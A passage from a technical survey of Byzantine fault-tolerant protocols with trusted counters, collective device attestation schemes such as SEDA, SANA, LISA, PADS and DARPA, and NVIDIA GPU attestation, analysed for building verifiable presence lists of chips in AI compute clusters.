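Bessani and colleagues reply that a protocol doesn't need to save the counter. In Hybster, an administrator checks each trusted component by remote attestation and then gives it a secret key for signing. The key and the counter exist only in protected memory. If the host restarts the component, both are lost, and the component can't sign anything until somebody sets it up again. The replica counts as faulty in the meantime. More than f such restarts would stop the service but wouldn't make it give conflicting results.

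For a planned restart, they suggest that the administrator ask the component for a copy of its state and reinstall that copy afterwards. This is safe only if the administrator is honest. In an AI cluster, the administrator would normally be the operator, who could reinstall an older copy instead.

The remaining objection, from Gupta and colleagues, is that MinBFT's replicas can't work on many requests in parallel because their counters have to go up in order. They propose FlexiTrust, a family of protocols that have 3f + 1 replicas and use only the leader's counter, once per request. With 97 replicas, FlexiTrust handled up to 185% more requests than the protocols with 2f + 1 replicas, and up to 100% more than protocols without trusted components.

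Bessani and colleagues answer that replicas can overlap successive requests or use a separate counter for each stream of requests. Hybster's components made more than a million signatures or checks per second on four processor cores. Bessani and colleagues also calculate that a FlexiTrust leader needs up to 50% more bandwidth than a MinBFT leader. They suspect the difference didn't show in the measurements because the tests never saturated the network.

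None of this matters much for attestation, where a chip might sign one report an hour. Even a counter that takes 50 milliseconds would be fast enough, and it would need only about 44,000 writes in five years. The rollback objection matters more than the other two because the operator controls the power and can restart the chip at any time.

### Three recent fault models

Later designs differ mainly in what they assume about the operators and how much of each machine they trust. In *Not eXactly Byzantine* (2025), Leinweber and Hartenstein consider a federation of at most a few dozen regulated organizations, such as transport companies that share a ticketing system. Up to f of the n replicas may behave arbitrarily towards one another, where n > 2f. The design assumes that operators don't attack their own trusted hardware or change the application's rules, and that they allow periods of reliable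 timing long enough for maintenance. A client then needs only one reply, because a replica may fail to answer but will not give a false result.

Their protocol, NxBFT, has no leader. Each replica proposes its own requests in every round and uses its trusted component to number and sign them. With 40 replicas, NxBFT processed 178,000 operations a second in a data centre and 20,000 with the delays of a worldwide network. These figures are also evidence against the claim that trusted counters force replicas to work on one request at a time.

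NxBFT's trusted components lose their state when they crash, and Leinweber and Hartenstein found that recovery can't be fully asynchronous. Before a crashed replica can return with a new key, the others have to agree on which messages it sent under the old one. Without a bound on delays, no replica can be sure it has received the same messages as the others, so recovery relies on a period with known delays.

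Recipe, by Giantsidi and colleagues, puts much more inside the trusted hardware. It takes an existing protocol that tolerates only crashes and runs it in a TEE on each of at least 2f + 1 machines. Each machine must pass remote attestation before it receives any keys. Messages carry a view, a channel and a sequence number, so the receiver can detect replays. The operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the network may all be malicious, but they can't change the protocol code.

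Giantsidi and colleagues converted four protocols this way. The converted protocols had up to 24 times the throughput of PBFT and up to 5.9 times that of Damysus, a 2022 protocol with small trusted components. Gupta and colleagues object to running a whole protocol in trusted hardware because it gives the trusted part more privileges than it needs. Running the whole protocol there also requires much more code to be free of bugs. An attestation engine that only signs reports puts far less in trusted hardware.

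Both systems assume that every machine has trusted hardware. *Breaking Fault Lines* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a conference in April 2027, assumes that only m of the n replicas have it. The number of faulty replicas, f, must then satisfy f < max(n/3, m/2).

With 100 replicas and no trusted hardware, the group can tolerate 33 faults. Adding trusted hardware to 68 of the replicas doesn't change this limit. With 69 it rises to 34, with 80 to 39, and with 100 to 49. Below the threshold, the replicas without trusted hardware can still act as the dishonest middle group in Dwork and colleagues' argument, even though the members of the other two groups can't equivocate.

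Above the threshold, the protocol accepts either of two kinds of approval. If m is 80 and f is 39, it takes 41 votes from replicas with trusted hardware or 61 from any replicas:

- Two groups of 41 among the 80 share at least two members, both with trusted hardware.
- A group of 41 and a group of 61 also share at least two members with trusted hardware.
- Two groups of 61 share at least 22 members. Only 20 replicas lack trusted hardware, so at least two of the 22 have it.

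In every case, at least one shared member can't vote for both sides.

Trusted hardware can make a protocol faster even when only some replicas have it. Wen and colleagues tested their system, Raftel, with trusted hardware on only f + 1 of 3f + 1 replicas, including the leaders. When f was 32, this meant 33 of 97 machines. On an emulated long-distance network, Raftel took 61% less time per decision than HotStuff, an established protocol without trusted hardware. Wen and colleagues exclude rollback attacks because, they argue, separate mechanisms can deal with them.

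The threshold would matter for a cluster that mixes chips from several generations or manufacturers. If 40 of 100 voting chips had no trusted counter, the counters in the other 60 would not raise the number of faults the group could tolerate. *DuoBFT* (2020) notes that compromising one trusted component is enough to break safety in this kind of design, so all of these higher limits depend on the trusted components staying intact.

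### Numbering the reports of an attestation engine

Suppose the attestation engine in every chip gave each report a number, one higher than the last, and signed the number with the report. Two different reports from one chip could never have the same number. But the three verifiers A, B and C each send their own nonces, so a chip's reports to them would have three different numbers. If the chip reported membership in one cluster to A and in another to B, the two verifiers would notice only after comparing reports.

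An engine that worked like Hybster's component would prevent this. It would sign at most one statement of cluster membership per period, with the period as part of the identifier, so each verifier could rely on that statement without asking the other verifiers. The verifiers would have to share one nonce for the period, such as an epoch identifier of the kind Birkholz and colleagues describe.

Numbering the reports would also reveal some that are missing. If the verifiers have reports 40 and 42 from chip c100, they know that its engine signed report 41. The chip was therefore not dead at the time, and either the network lost the report or somebody withheld it. If the host kept a copy, the operator can still hand it over. If report 41 contains a nonce from noon and report 42 arrived just after one o'clock, the engine must have signed report 41 between those times, because it signs reports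 in order.

An operator can hide c100 without leaving a gap in the report numbers by blocking the nonce before it reaches the engine. The engine then signs nothing, and the next report is number 41 however long the chip was silent. This would be harder if the engine signed a report every hour by its own clock, without waiting for a nonce. A chip hidden for six hours while it ran an undeclared job would then come back with about six report numbers missing, while a chip that had been without power would have none missing. However, a healthy chip cut off for six hours by a broken cable would also have about six missing. The method would require a clock that the host can't stop, and it would provide no information about a chip that never answers again.

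If the 100 chips voted on the list, trusted counters would raise the limit on Byzantine faults under partial synchrony from 33 to 49. This would still require at least 51 honest hosts. An engine measures its own chip when it writes an attestation report, but the host supplies the content of a vote. An operator who controls all 100 hosts can therefore have every engine sign the same false vote once, without equivocation.

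Restarting a chip could undo all of these protections. Hybster avoids rollback because its component loses its signing key along with its counter, but an H100's identity key is in fuses and survives every restart. If the counter returned to an old value, the engine could sign a second, different report 41 with the same key. The operator could also run c100 on an undeclared job for six hours, then use a restart to restore the counter to its earlier value. The next report would follow directly from the last one the verifiers had seen, hiding the gap.

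Creating a new signing key at each start would not be enough, because a verifier who didn't know about the latest start might accept reports signed with the old key while another accepted reports signed with the new one. The engine would need to keep either the counter or a count of its restarts in permanent memory that the operator can't reset, and include that count in every report.

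## Attesting large groups of devices at once, 2015 to 2024

Protocols with trusted components assume that somebody has already checked which machines take part. From 2015, security researchers worked on checking thousands of devices at once. They designed for sensors, factory controllers and drones, which have little computing power and can often reach only their nearest neighbours. Challenging each device separately would take too long, so in collective attestation, or swarm attestation, the devices check one another or combine their reports on the way to the verifier. A device counts as healthy if a hash of its software matches an approved value, and compromised otherwise.

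Research on attesting large groups of devices at once was the first to combine attestation with group membership, because a verifier can't declare a whole group healthy without knowing how many devices belong to it.

### Adding up counts in a tree

The first scheme came from Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, in *SEDA*, in 2015. It works in four steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device, d1, which creates a session number and sends it to its neighbours.
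2. Each device takes the first neighbour that sends it the session number as its parent, then passes the number on. The links between parents and children form a spanning tree, which connects every device to d1 by exactly one route.
3. Each device sends its parent a hash of its own software and two counts for the devices below it: how many took part and how many passed. Both carry an authentication code made with a key that only those two neighbours share.
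4. The parent checks the hash, adds the child's result to its own counts and reports to its own parent. At the top, d1 signs the totals.

In a group of s devices, the verifier accepts only if d1 reports that s − 1 other devices took part and s − 1 passed, and d1's own software is correct. Suppose there are five devices, with d2 and d3 below d1, and d4 and d5 below d3. If all are healthy, d1 reports that four took part and four passed. If d5 has altered software, d1 reports that four took part and three passed. If d5 does not respond, both totals are three.

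The totals therefore show how many devices were silent in this example, but the verifier rejects the group in both cases. Asokan and colleagues count silent devices as compromised because neither silent nor compromised devices work properly. If d3 goes silent after collecting its children's reports, the verifier also loses the results for d4 and d5.

In simulations with up to a million devices, the running time on tree-shaped networks grew only logarithmically with the number of devices. But each parent reports the results for every device below it, so an attacker who extracts the keys from one device can forge the results for that device and all its descendants.

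### One signature for many devices

SANA, from 2016, removes the need to trust the devices in between. Each device i has a secret number xᵢ and a public key g^xᵢ, where g is a fixed public value. It signs a message M by computing H(M)^xᵢ, where H is a hash function. The message contains the verifier's nonce and a hash of the approved software versions, so all healthy devices sign the same M. Devices along the route multiply the signatures they receive, which adds the exponents:

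σ = H(M)^(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Multiplying the public keys gives K = g^(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ). The verifier then checks that e(σ, g) = e(H(M), K), where e is a pairing, a function for which e(aˣ, b) = e(a, bˣ). One check covers any number of healthy devices. A compromised device signs its actual software hash instead, and the verifier handles that signature separately.

If d5 doesn't sign, its secret number is missing from σ, and the check fails unless the verifier also removes d5's key from K. The combined signature is therefore valid only for the exact set of devices that signed, as a presence list requires. A dishonest device on the route can still drop a signature, although it can't forge one.

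In *SANA*, Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues simulated a million devices and found that the whole procedure took 2.5 seconds. Signing alone takes a small device about 2.2 seconds. The combined signature is 32 bytes, as is each public key. If 650 chips in a cluster of 100,000 did not respond, the combined signature and the public keys of those 650 would take up about 21 kilobytes, whereas separate signatures from the other chips would take up about 3.2 megabytes.

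Anyone with the public keys can check the result, so several verifiers can use the same evidence. But the operator could give two verifiers different combined signatures, one that includes c100 and one that doesn't, and both would be valid.

### How much a group result reveals

Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, in *LIghtweight Swarm Attestation*, proposed a measure for comparing such schemes in 2017, the quality of swarm attestation. It has four main levels:

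- Binary: the verifier learns only whether the whole group passed.
- Intermediate: it learns something more, such as how many devices passed.
- List: it learns which devices passed.
- Full: it also learns how they are connected.

A presence list needs at least the third level. In the earlier example with three verifiers, A and C each had answers from 98 of 100 chips, but not from the same 98. If they had received only counts, they would have appeared to agree.

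Carpent and colleagues also designed two protocols, LISAα and LISAs. In LISAα, which is asynchronous, every device sends its own report, and the others only forward it. The verifier can then tell which devices passed, which failed and which didn't reply. In LISAs, which is synchronous, each device waits for its children's reports, checks them, and sends its parent one merged list. This reduces traffic, but a compromised device can't produce a valid report in LISAs, so the verifier can't distinguish devices that failed from those that didn't reply.

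The two versions also react differently to a broken link. In LISAα, a device has to stay connected to its parent while all its descendants' reports pass through, but reports sent before a break still count. LISAs uses each link only three times, but the verifier loses a whole branch if a link is down when it is needed. A broken link cannot make an infected device pass in either version.

The verifier has to wait long enough for the slowest possible arrangement, in which the devices form a single line. For LISAα, Carpent and colleagues set the deadline at

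t = tₐ + n·t_MAC + 2n·tₜ + tₛ

where tₐ is the time a device needs to check itself, t_MAC the time to check a message, tₜ the time to send one, and tₛ some slack. With 0.5 seconds for the self-check, 48 milliseconds for a message check and 20 for sending, 100 devices in a line need 9.3 seconds plus slack.

### Five devices without a tree

A tree is hard to maintain when devices move around. *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) replaced the tree with a copy of the whole group's results on every device. A protected clock in each device triggers a check of that device's software at a secret, pseudorandom time. The device then keeps a vector with a two-bit status for each device in the group: 00 for compromised, 10 for healthy and 11 for unknown. At first it knows only its own status.

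The devices repeatedly broadcast their vectors to whichever neighbours are in range. For each entry, a device that receives a vector keeps the minimum of its own value and the received one, so "healthy" replaces "unknown", and "compromised" replaces both.

Suppose devices d1, d2, d3 and d4 are in a line, each in range only of the devices next to it, and d5 is out of range of all of them. Device d3 has altered software, but its protected attestation code still works. In the table, H means healthy, C means compromised and ? means unknown, and the five entries are for d1 to d5 in order.

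| Copy held by | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | H ? ? ? ? | H H ? ? ? | H H C ? ? | H H C H ? |
| d2 | ? H ? ? ? | H H C ? ? | H H C H ? | H H C H ? |
| d3 | ? ? C ? ? | ? H C H ? | H H C H ? | H H C H ? |
| d4 | ? ? ? H ? | ? ? C H ? | ? H C H ? | H H C H ? |
| d5 | ? ? ? ? H | ? ? ? ? H | ? ? ? ? H | ? ? ? ? H |

After three rounds, the four connected devices have identical copies, and a verifier can get the result from any healthy one. If d5 then comes into range of d4, d5's H reaches d4 in the next round and d1 three rounds later.

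The minimum is the same whatever order the vectors arrive in, and receiving a vector twice doesn't change it. SEDA adds numbers instead, so it would count a device twice if the device reported by two routes, which is partly why it needs its tree.

Ambrosin and colleagues simulated PADS on 128 to 8,196 devices that followed random paths, with a radio range of at most 75 metres and a broadcast every half second. Even in the largest group, 95% of the devices had received the status of 95% of the reachable ones in less than 70 seconds, averaged over 50 runs. On fixed trees of up to about 16,000 devices, PADS was faster than SANA, mainly because its cryptography is simpler.

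The measure leaves out unreachable devices, so a high score gives no information about a hidden one. Nor does a high score mean that the devices agree, since two copies that each cover 95% of the group may lack different entries. Ambrosin and colleagues fixed the set of devices from the start and left joining and leaving for later work. Message size would not be a problem for a GPU cluster, since a vector for 100,000 chips takes about 25 kilobytes.

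A more serious weakness of the tested version is that all the devices share one secret key. Anyone who extracts it from a single device can send false vectors in any device's name. Honest devices would never change a C back to an H, so the attacker couldn't clear a device whose C had already spread. But the minimum rule would let the attacker turn a ? into an H and so list an absent chip as present. For a presence list, each chip would need to sign its own entry.

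### Absence as a sign of tampering

SEDA, LISA and PADS mainly defend against altered software and assume that nobody opens the devices. *DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) dropped that assumption. It reasoned that an attacker has to switch off or disconnect a device before taking it apart to read out its keys, and estimated that such attacks take several hours to weeks. If devices watch for absences shorter than the quickest attack, they should notice every such attack.

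Each device regularly broadcasts a heartbeat, a signed message with the current time, and the others forward it until every device has it. Each device logs the heartbeats it receives. The verifier later collects the logs. If each log contains every heartbeat from every device, no device was absent from the network long enough for someone to open it.

The interval between heartbeats, t_hb, has to satisfy

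2·t_acc < t_hb < T_cap − t_acc − δ

where T_cap is the shortest time an attack can take, δ is the largest difference between two clocks, and t_acc is δ plus the longest message delay. If an attack takes at least four hours, clocks differ by at most one second and messages take at most nine, t_acc is ten seconds. The interval can then be anything from just over 20 seconds to just under four hours, so an hourly heartbeat would do.

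This depends entirely on T_cap. An attacker with a faster method could return the device before it missed a heartbeat. The scheme also does not cover side-channel attacks, which extract keys from a running device by measuring, for example, its power consumption.

At least one device must remain unopened so that its log shows the absences of the others, but nobody needs to know which device it is. Ibrahim and colleagues consider it impossible to defend against an attacker who opens every device. They also accept false alarms, because a lost message or a broken device leaves the same gap in the logs as an attack.

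In a large GPU cluster, false alarms would be constant. At Meta's failure rates and with one-day repairs, several hundred of 100,000 chips would be silent at any moment, and DARPA would flag them all as possibly opened. The alarms would have some justification, because someone could open a chip during a day in a repair shop, but a verifier could hardly inspect every flagged chip.

The traffic would also be heavy, because every device logs every other device's heartbeat. That comes to 9,900 log entries per round for 100 devices and about ten billion for 100,000.

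Asokan and colleagues had already sketched a simpler form of absence detection in the SEDA paper. The devices would regularly build a tree, collect the identities of everyone present, and compare them with a master list. To save computing time, they could check only that each device was present, without checking its software. The devices would thus keep their own presence list. Any device on the master list that failed to appear would count as untrusted from then on.

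### What silence means in forty protocols

By 2024, dozens of collective attestation protocols used different names for the same roles and made different assumptions about attackers. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compared 40 of them. Its definitions of correctness make precise how a protocol treats devices that do not respond. A result is weakly correct if every device reported as healthy really was healthy, and strongly correct if, in addition, every device reported as unhealthy really was unhealthy.

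A protocol that counts silent devices as unhealthy can be weakly correct at best, because a healthy device may be silent. In the review's classification, 16 of the 40 protocols aim only for weak correctness and 24 aim for the strong kind. PADS aims for the strong kind and can do so because "unknown" makes no claim about a device's health. The schemes described above differ as follows:

| Scheme | What the verifier receives | How it treats a silent device |
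|---|---|---|
| SEDA | Two totals | As compromised |
| SANA | A combined signature and a list of exceptions | As a key to remove before the check |
| LISAα | A report from each device | In a separate set, "no reply" |
| LISAs | A merged list of devices that passed | In the same set as devices that failed |
| PADS | A vector of statuses | As unknown |
| DARPA | Logs of heartbeats | As possibly opened |

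Other protocols act in stages when a device goes silent. In HolA, when a device misses an attestation, its neighbours start a heartbeat check. They treat the device as captured only if it remains absent for as long as a physical attack would take. A cluster could use the same approach to handle a restarting server without raising an alarm.

Ahmadi and colleagues also distinguish synchronous results, which describe all devices at one moment, from asynchronous ones, which may describe them at different moments. In an asynchronous scheme, malware could move between devices and leave each one before it is checked. The distinction also matters when counting the chips in a cluster. If a cluster has room for 100 chips and the operator replaces ten during a month, an asynchronous list for that month can correctly name 110 chips, although no more than 100 ever ran at the same time.

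The review found flaws in several designs. In SIMPLE+, from 2020, all devices share two keys with the verifier, so opening one device lets an attacker impersonate the entire group. ATT-Auth, from 2018, is meant to let the device and the verifier authenticate each other, but it has no nonce or timestamp to prevent replay of old messages. SAP's designers acknowledged that their protocol didn't handle replays either. Two other protocols protect the answers against replay but not the requests. Heartbeat schemes can raise a false alarm after a single failed transmission.

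Most of the protocols also rest on proof sketches or informal arguments. Ahmadi and colleagues used an automated prover to check SIMPLE+ with two devices and up to two rounds, and confirmed that it is weakly but not strongly correct. They classified the other 39 protocols by what the designers were aiming for.

### One operator in control of every link

The main reason for combining reports is much weaker in a GPU cluster. Separate 32-byte signatures from 100,000 chips total 3.2 megabytes, which is very little for such a network. Checking them one by one would take about 14 minutes at the speed Ambrosin and colleagues measured for SANA on a small rented cloud server. A verifier who sends a challenge every hour could therefore collect a separate report from each chip, without trusting any chip to vouch for others.

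The assumption that the trusted parts stay intact holds against an operator who changes only software, because the host can't read the attestation engine's key. It is less safe against physical attack, since the operator owns the building and can remove any chip for as long as it likes. An operator might open every chip, which is the case Ibrahim and colleagues exclude. Each chip should therefore have its own key, as in SANA, so that opening one chip lets the operator forge only that chip's reports.

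SEDA and SANA also assume an honest operator, who installs the keys and decides which software is acceptable. In a cluster, the manufacturer can do both instead, as NVIDIA already does for the H100. The expected number of devices would have to come from the register of known chips and outside evidence of their locations, not from the operator.

SEDA and DARPA make assumptions about the network that don't hold when a chip's operator may be the attacker. SEDA needs every device to be reachable while the protocol runs, and DARPA needs a path between any two devices at all times. Both exclude attacks that block communication, on the grounds that the attacker wants to remain unnoticed. That is reasonable for malware, but an operator can hide a chip by blocking its communication.

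Counting unresponsive chips as unhealthy would at least force the operator to explain each one, but a hidden chip would still be hard to distinguish from a broken one.

PADS's secret timing wouldn't help much either. It stops malware from erasing itself just before a check, but the operator can block c100's broadcasts after the check without knowing when it happened. Every other chip's copy will then keep the entry "unknown", which is at least accurate. The operator has to cut c100 off before the first broadcast gets out, because once c100's H reaches an honest chip, the operator can't erase it from that chip's copy.

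The last common assumption is that there is a single, honest verifier. In LISA, as its designers describe it, the verifier and all the devices share one secret key. That is harmless if everyone trusts the verifier. But if three rival governments had the key, each could forge a report from any chip, so none could prove to the others that a report was real. Public-key signatures solve this problem because a verifier can check them without being able to produce them.

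## How GPU servers, racks and fleets are attested, 2024 to 2026

Several verifiers could check the same signed reports from NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs. But most of the systems NVIDIA has shipped around these reports assume one verifier, usually a customer who rents a server and wants to keep the server's owner from reading their data. NVIDIA doesn't describe any of these systems as a membership protocol, but each produces a list of chips, so one can ask who names the members, who checks them, when the list can change and what happens when a chip doesn't respond.

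### Eight GPUs and four switches

A standard server for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the H100 and H200, has eight GPUs, connected by fast links called NVLink through four switch chips called NVSwitches. NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects data from the server's owner while programs are using it, at first treated the links and switches as untrusted, so the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent one another. This slowed some workloads, as NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* explains. A newer mode, protected PCIe, leaves this traffic unencrypted and trusts the switches with it, so the customer must check the switches as well as the GPUs.

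The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine (VM), a virtual computer whose memory the host can't read. All eight GPUs and all four switches must belong to the same VM. NVIDIA's *Architecture* sets out the check, which works roughly as follows:

1. The user starts the checking tool and chooses either a local verifier or NVIDIA's remote attestation service.
2. The tool counts the GPUs and switches.
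3. It confirms that the owner has configured each device for confidential computing.
4. It collects a signed report from every GPU, or loads the reports from a file that the user supplies, and the chosen verifier checks them.
5. If the GPUs pass, the tool does the same for the switches.
6. If the switches pass, it checks the topology, meaning how the devices are connected.
7. It sets the GPUs to a ready state and shows the user the results.

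In the sample run from NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool finds eight GPUs and four switches. It creates one nonce for all the GPUs and another for all the switches, then reports success at five stages.

NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* shows that the tool's user can supply both the nonce and the evidence files. This is harmless when customers check their own servers. But an operator who ran the tool and sent the results to a government could load last month's reports with last month's nonce, and the two would match. To detect this, the government would have to issue the nonce itself and check for it in the results.

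### What the topology check compares

NVIDIA says the topology check confirms that the devices are securely connected in the "expected configuration", but doesn't define that configuration. The verifier's claims, its detailed findings about each device, give a better idea. In their current version, NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* includes an optional list of a switch's interfaces to GPUs, and its *GPU Claims* includes an optional list of a GPU's interfaces to switches. The claims for the device at each end of a link can therefore identify the device at the other end.

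In a complete server, each of the eight GPUs connects to all four switches, which makes 32 GPU-switch pairs. Each pair can appear in both the GPU's list and the switch's list. The tool most likely checks that every GPU lists the same four switches and every switch lists the same eight GPUs.

A switch's claims can include the switch's own identifier, so a verifier can check that the switches listed in the GPUs' claims are the ones that attested. A GPU's claims have no such identifier, so a verifier who has only the claims can count the GPUs in a switch's list but can't tell which entry belongs to which attested GPU.

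Even so, a switch's list could be valuable for a presence list, because it is evidence about a chip from one of its neighbours. A silent chip can't attest to its own presence, but four switches might still list it. Suppose an operator wants to hide the eighth GPU, g8:

- If g8 stays connected to the switches but the operator keeps it out of the VM, the software won't find it. NVIDIA's *Collecting and Verifying Evidence* explains that the software gathers reports from all "available" GPUs, which would now be seven. If the switches still list eight, a verifier who compares the two numbers will notice the difference.
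- If the operator removes g8 or shuts down its links, the switches probably list only seven GPUs. The check then fails only if the tool insists on eight. NVIDIA's prerequisites call for eight GPUs, but its description of the check doesn't say whether that number is fixed or comes from the count in step 2.
- If the operator has a second server, the first server's switches have no NVLink connection to it, and the check passes as before.

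The last case matters most for a cluster because the check covers only the connections inside one server. Its result is the same whether that server works alone or exchanges data with a thousand others over an ordinary network.

In membership-protocol terms, the tool has one fixed view, which one verifier checks once. The server's hardware determines the members. The tool has no step for removing a broken GPU or admitting a replacement, so the user has to run the whole check again. With only one view and one verifier, agreement and the properties that concern changes between views hold trivially. If the tool counts a GPU but gets no valid report from it, the check stops before it reaches the switches.

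These rules suit the customer, since an extra GPU in another building is no threat to the data in this one.

### Eight Blackwell GPUs and two verifiers

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic without going back to Hopper's older arrangement. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* explains that this puts the switches outside the trusted computing base, the set of parts that a customer has to trust. A verifier protecting data no longer needs to attest them. That could weaken a presence list, because a verifier that stops collecting the switches' reports also loses their lists of neighbours. Each Blackwell GPU may still be able to list its switches, but the verifier gets no list from a GPU that doesn't respond.

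NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 listed confidential computing on Hopper with eight GPUs and four switches (NVIDIA, 2025). They listed Blackwell only with single GPUs, but NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes support for up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party verifies such a system, using one signed report from the processor and another from the GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published in April, still described confidential computing on GPUs as limited to one GPU at a time, which was already out of date for Hopper. Its broader objection still applies, because large training runs use thousands of chips and these checks cover up to eight.

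Customers can also use Intel's attestation service. According to Intel (2026), the customer's software collects reports from the server's processor and the supported GPUs it finds, then sends them all to Intel. Intel checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA. One request can cover at most eight GPUs. The reply contains an overall pass or fail and findings for each GPU.

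Intel describes the two companies as independent verifiers, but they don't vote on the same question, because only NVIDIA judges the GPUs. If NVIDIA's service doesn't respond, Intel issues no result. A second verifier would normally help a system survive the failure of the first, but here either company's failure can leave the customer without a result. A missing result for eight GPUs is therefore not evidence that any of them failed to respond. Intel also offers a local verifier for the GPU reports, but it still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and revocation data.

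A verifier could cover 100,000 GPUs with 12,500 such requests. The results would identify individual chips but wouldn't show that the 12,500 servers belonged to the same cluster.

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, when a workload starts. A presence list built from startup checks alone would still include a GPU that the operator removed an hour later.

### A rack as one system

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack that connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs by NVLink. NVIDIA says it is in full production and advertises confidential computing across the whole rack. In June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) announced a conference talk on extending attestation to this scale, including a "multi-node solution" for systems made up of several computers and the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system.

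The rack is the largest unit that NVIDIA's 2026 documents describe as a single system for attestation. A verifier of several racks would have to combine their attestation results and find other evidence that the racks worked together. NVIDIA is helping to build an installation in Japan whose 27,500 Rubin GPUs would fill about 382 such racks.

Nertney and Gilson list the problem of how to bind separate components into a trusted group so that nobody can relay answers or substitute parts. This problem matters directly for presence lists, because a rack would still return 72 valid signatures if its operator had moved one GPU elsewhere and relayed challenges to it.

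The switches could help expose this by identifying the GPUs on their own links. But a substitute might easily copy an identifier that a GPU only announces. It would be safer for the switch to challenge the GPU's key over the link and include the answer in its own signed report. The verifier could then check that the same GPU answered both the switch and the remote challenge.

A rack also contains many more signers than its 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the newest NVLink switches and network cards, which have their own attestation. One switch system can contain several signers. NVIDIA lists separate components, each with its own key, that attest the management controller's software, the processor's boot software and the switch firmware. A complete view of a rack would have to specify which of these parts are members and which can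 fail without invalidating the rest.

The all-or-nothing rule of the Hopper check would exclude many working GPUs at this scale. If the Japanese installation's GPUs failed at the rates Meta measured on its older servers, it would have between 8 and 22 failures a day. If each failure made a different rack fail its check and took a day to repair, between 576 and 1,584 GPUs would be missing from the list at any moment, most of them working. A verifier could avoid this by accepting results for individual chips, or by letting a rack install a new view that leaves out the broken chip.

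### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA also offers Fleet Intelligence, free software for monitoring data-centre GPUs. It has been generally available since May 2026. The operator installs a program, called an agent, on each server. NVIDIA says the agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a cloud service, where the operator can see an inventory of the whole fleet, which can span many data centres.

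The agent can also collect a signed report from each GPU. NVIDIA's attestation service passes or fails the report, once a day or whenever the operator asks. Attestation works for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Fleet Intelligence also monitors Hopper GPUs but doesn't attest them, so the inventory can contain GPUs whose entries aren't backed by a signed report.

When NVIDIA first announced the service, it stressed that customers would choose whether to install it and that its GPUs have no tracking hardware or kill switches. Membership therefore depends on the operator. A server's chips appear in the inventory only if the operator installs the agent and enrolls the server.

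Suppose an operator has 1,000 Blackwell servers and installs the agent on 900 of them. All 7,200 GPUs in those servers pass their daily check, so the inventory shows a healthy fleet. The other 800 GPUs cause no failed check or alert, because the service does not require reports from them.

An opt-in list shows only which servers reported, so it can miss others that were present. A membership protocol that covers only its own members has the same limit. If an enrolled server stops reporting, the service still has a record of it, and the operator's reports can include downtime.

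Even an enrolled GPU, if checked once a day, could spend almost 24 hours in another cluster between two successful checks. NVIDIA's description of the signed evidence covers the GPU's integrity, but not readings such as utilisation or the physical location listed for a server. The agent runs on the operator's host, so a dishonest operator could probably alter those details without invalidating the GPU's signature.

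An outsider could learn more from the inventory by comparing it with another list. If the operator bought 8,000 GPUs according to sales records but has enrolled only 7,200, the outsider can ask about the other 800. As long as enrolment is voluntary, the operator can reply that it chose not to enrol them. Their absence would be suspicious only if the operator were required to enrol every chip.

Nertney and Gilson mention another route, out-of-band attestation, which generally means collecting reports through a server's separate management hardware instead of its main operating system. A verifier could then reach chips without relying on an agent in that operating system. But the operator usually owns the management network too, and can disconnect it.

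The table compares the two server checks with Fleet Intelligence.

| System | Who names the members | Who checks | When the list can change | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper server | The owner, by assigning all eight GPUs and four switches to one VM | The customer, locally or through NVIDIA | When the user runs the check again | A device that the tool has counted makes the check fail |
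| Blackwell server through Intel's service | The customer's software, from the GPUs it finds | NVIDIA for the GPUs, Intel for the processor | With each new request | A GPU may be missing, or a verifier may be unavailable |
| Fleet Intelligence | The operator, by enrolling servers | NVIDIA | Whenever the operator adds or removes an agent | Possible downtime for an enrolled server, and nothing at all for any other |

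### Identifying chips by their timing

Customers cannot get signed reports from many rented GPUs, especially consumer models. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried to identify such chips by tiny differences in their timing. A GPU has many processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, at different distances from its memory. Their program measures how many clock cycles each block needs to read from different parts of memory, and uses the resulting table of delays as the chip's fingerprint.

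The program summarises the measurements in a small "topology certificate", with hashes of the data, the program and its settings. A verifier can check the certificate without owning a GPU. The "topology" is the layout inside one chip, not the connections between chips in a server.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs, each a different model. To measure stability, they ran an RTX 5090, a consumer card, at full load for six hours and took a fingerprint about once a minute. The typical variation was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. Every fingerprint had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the first.

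One test of how well fingerprints separate chips compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. The measurements were adjusted so that neither the average delay nor the overall spread could identify the card. Each processing block was then assigned to whichever card contained the most similar other block, and all 358 assignments were correct.

The 100% figure is less impressive because the two cards are different products, with different numbers of processing blocks and amounts of cache, so a customer could tell them apart without a fingerprint. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their test doesn't show that the method can separate two chips of the same model, and cite earlier research for that claim.

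A cluster usually has thousands of chips of the same model. Among 100,000 such chips there are about five billion pairs, so if one pair in a million had fingerprints too similar to distinguish, about 5,000 pairs would be ambiguous. A verifier would also need to know whether fingerprints remain recognizable after months of use, which a six-hour test can't show.

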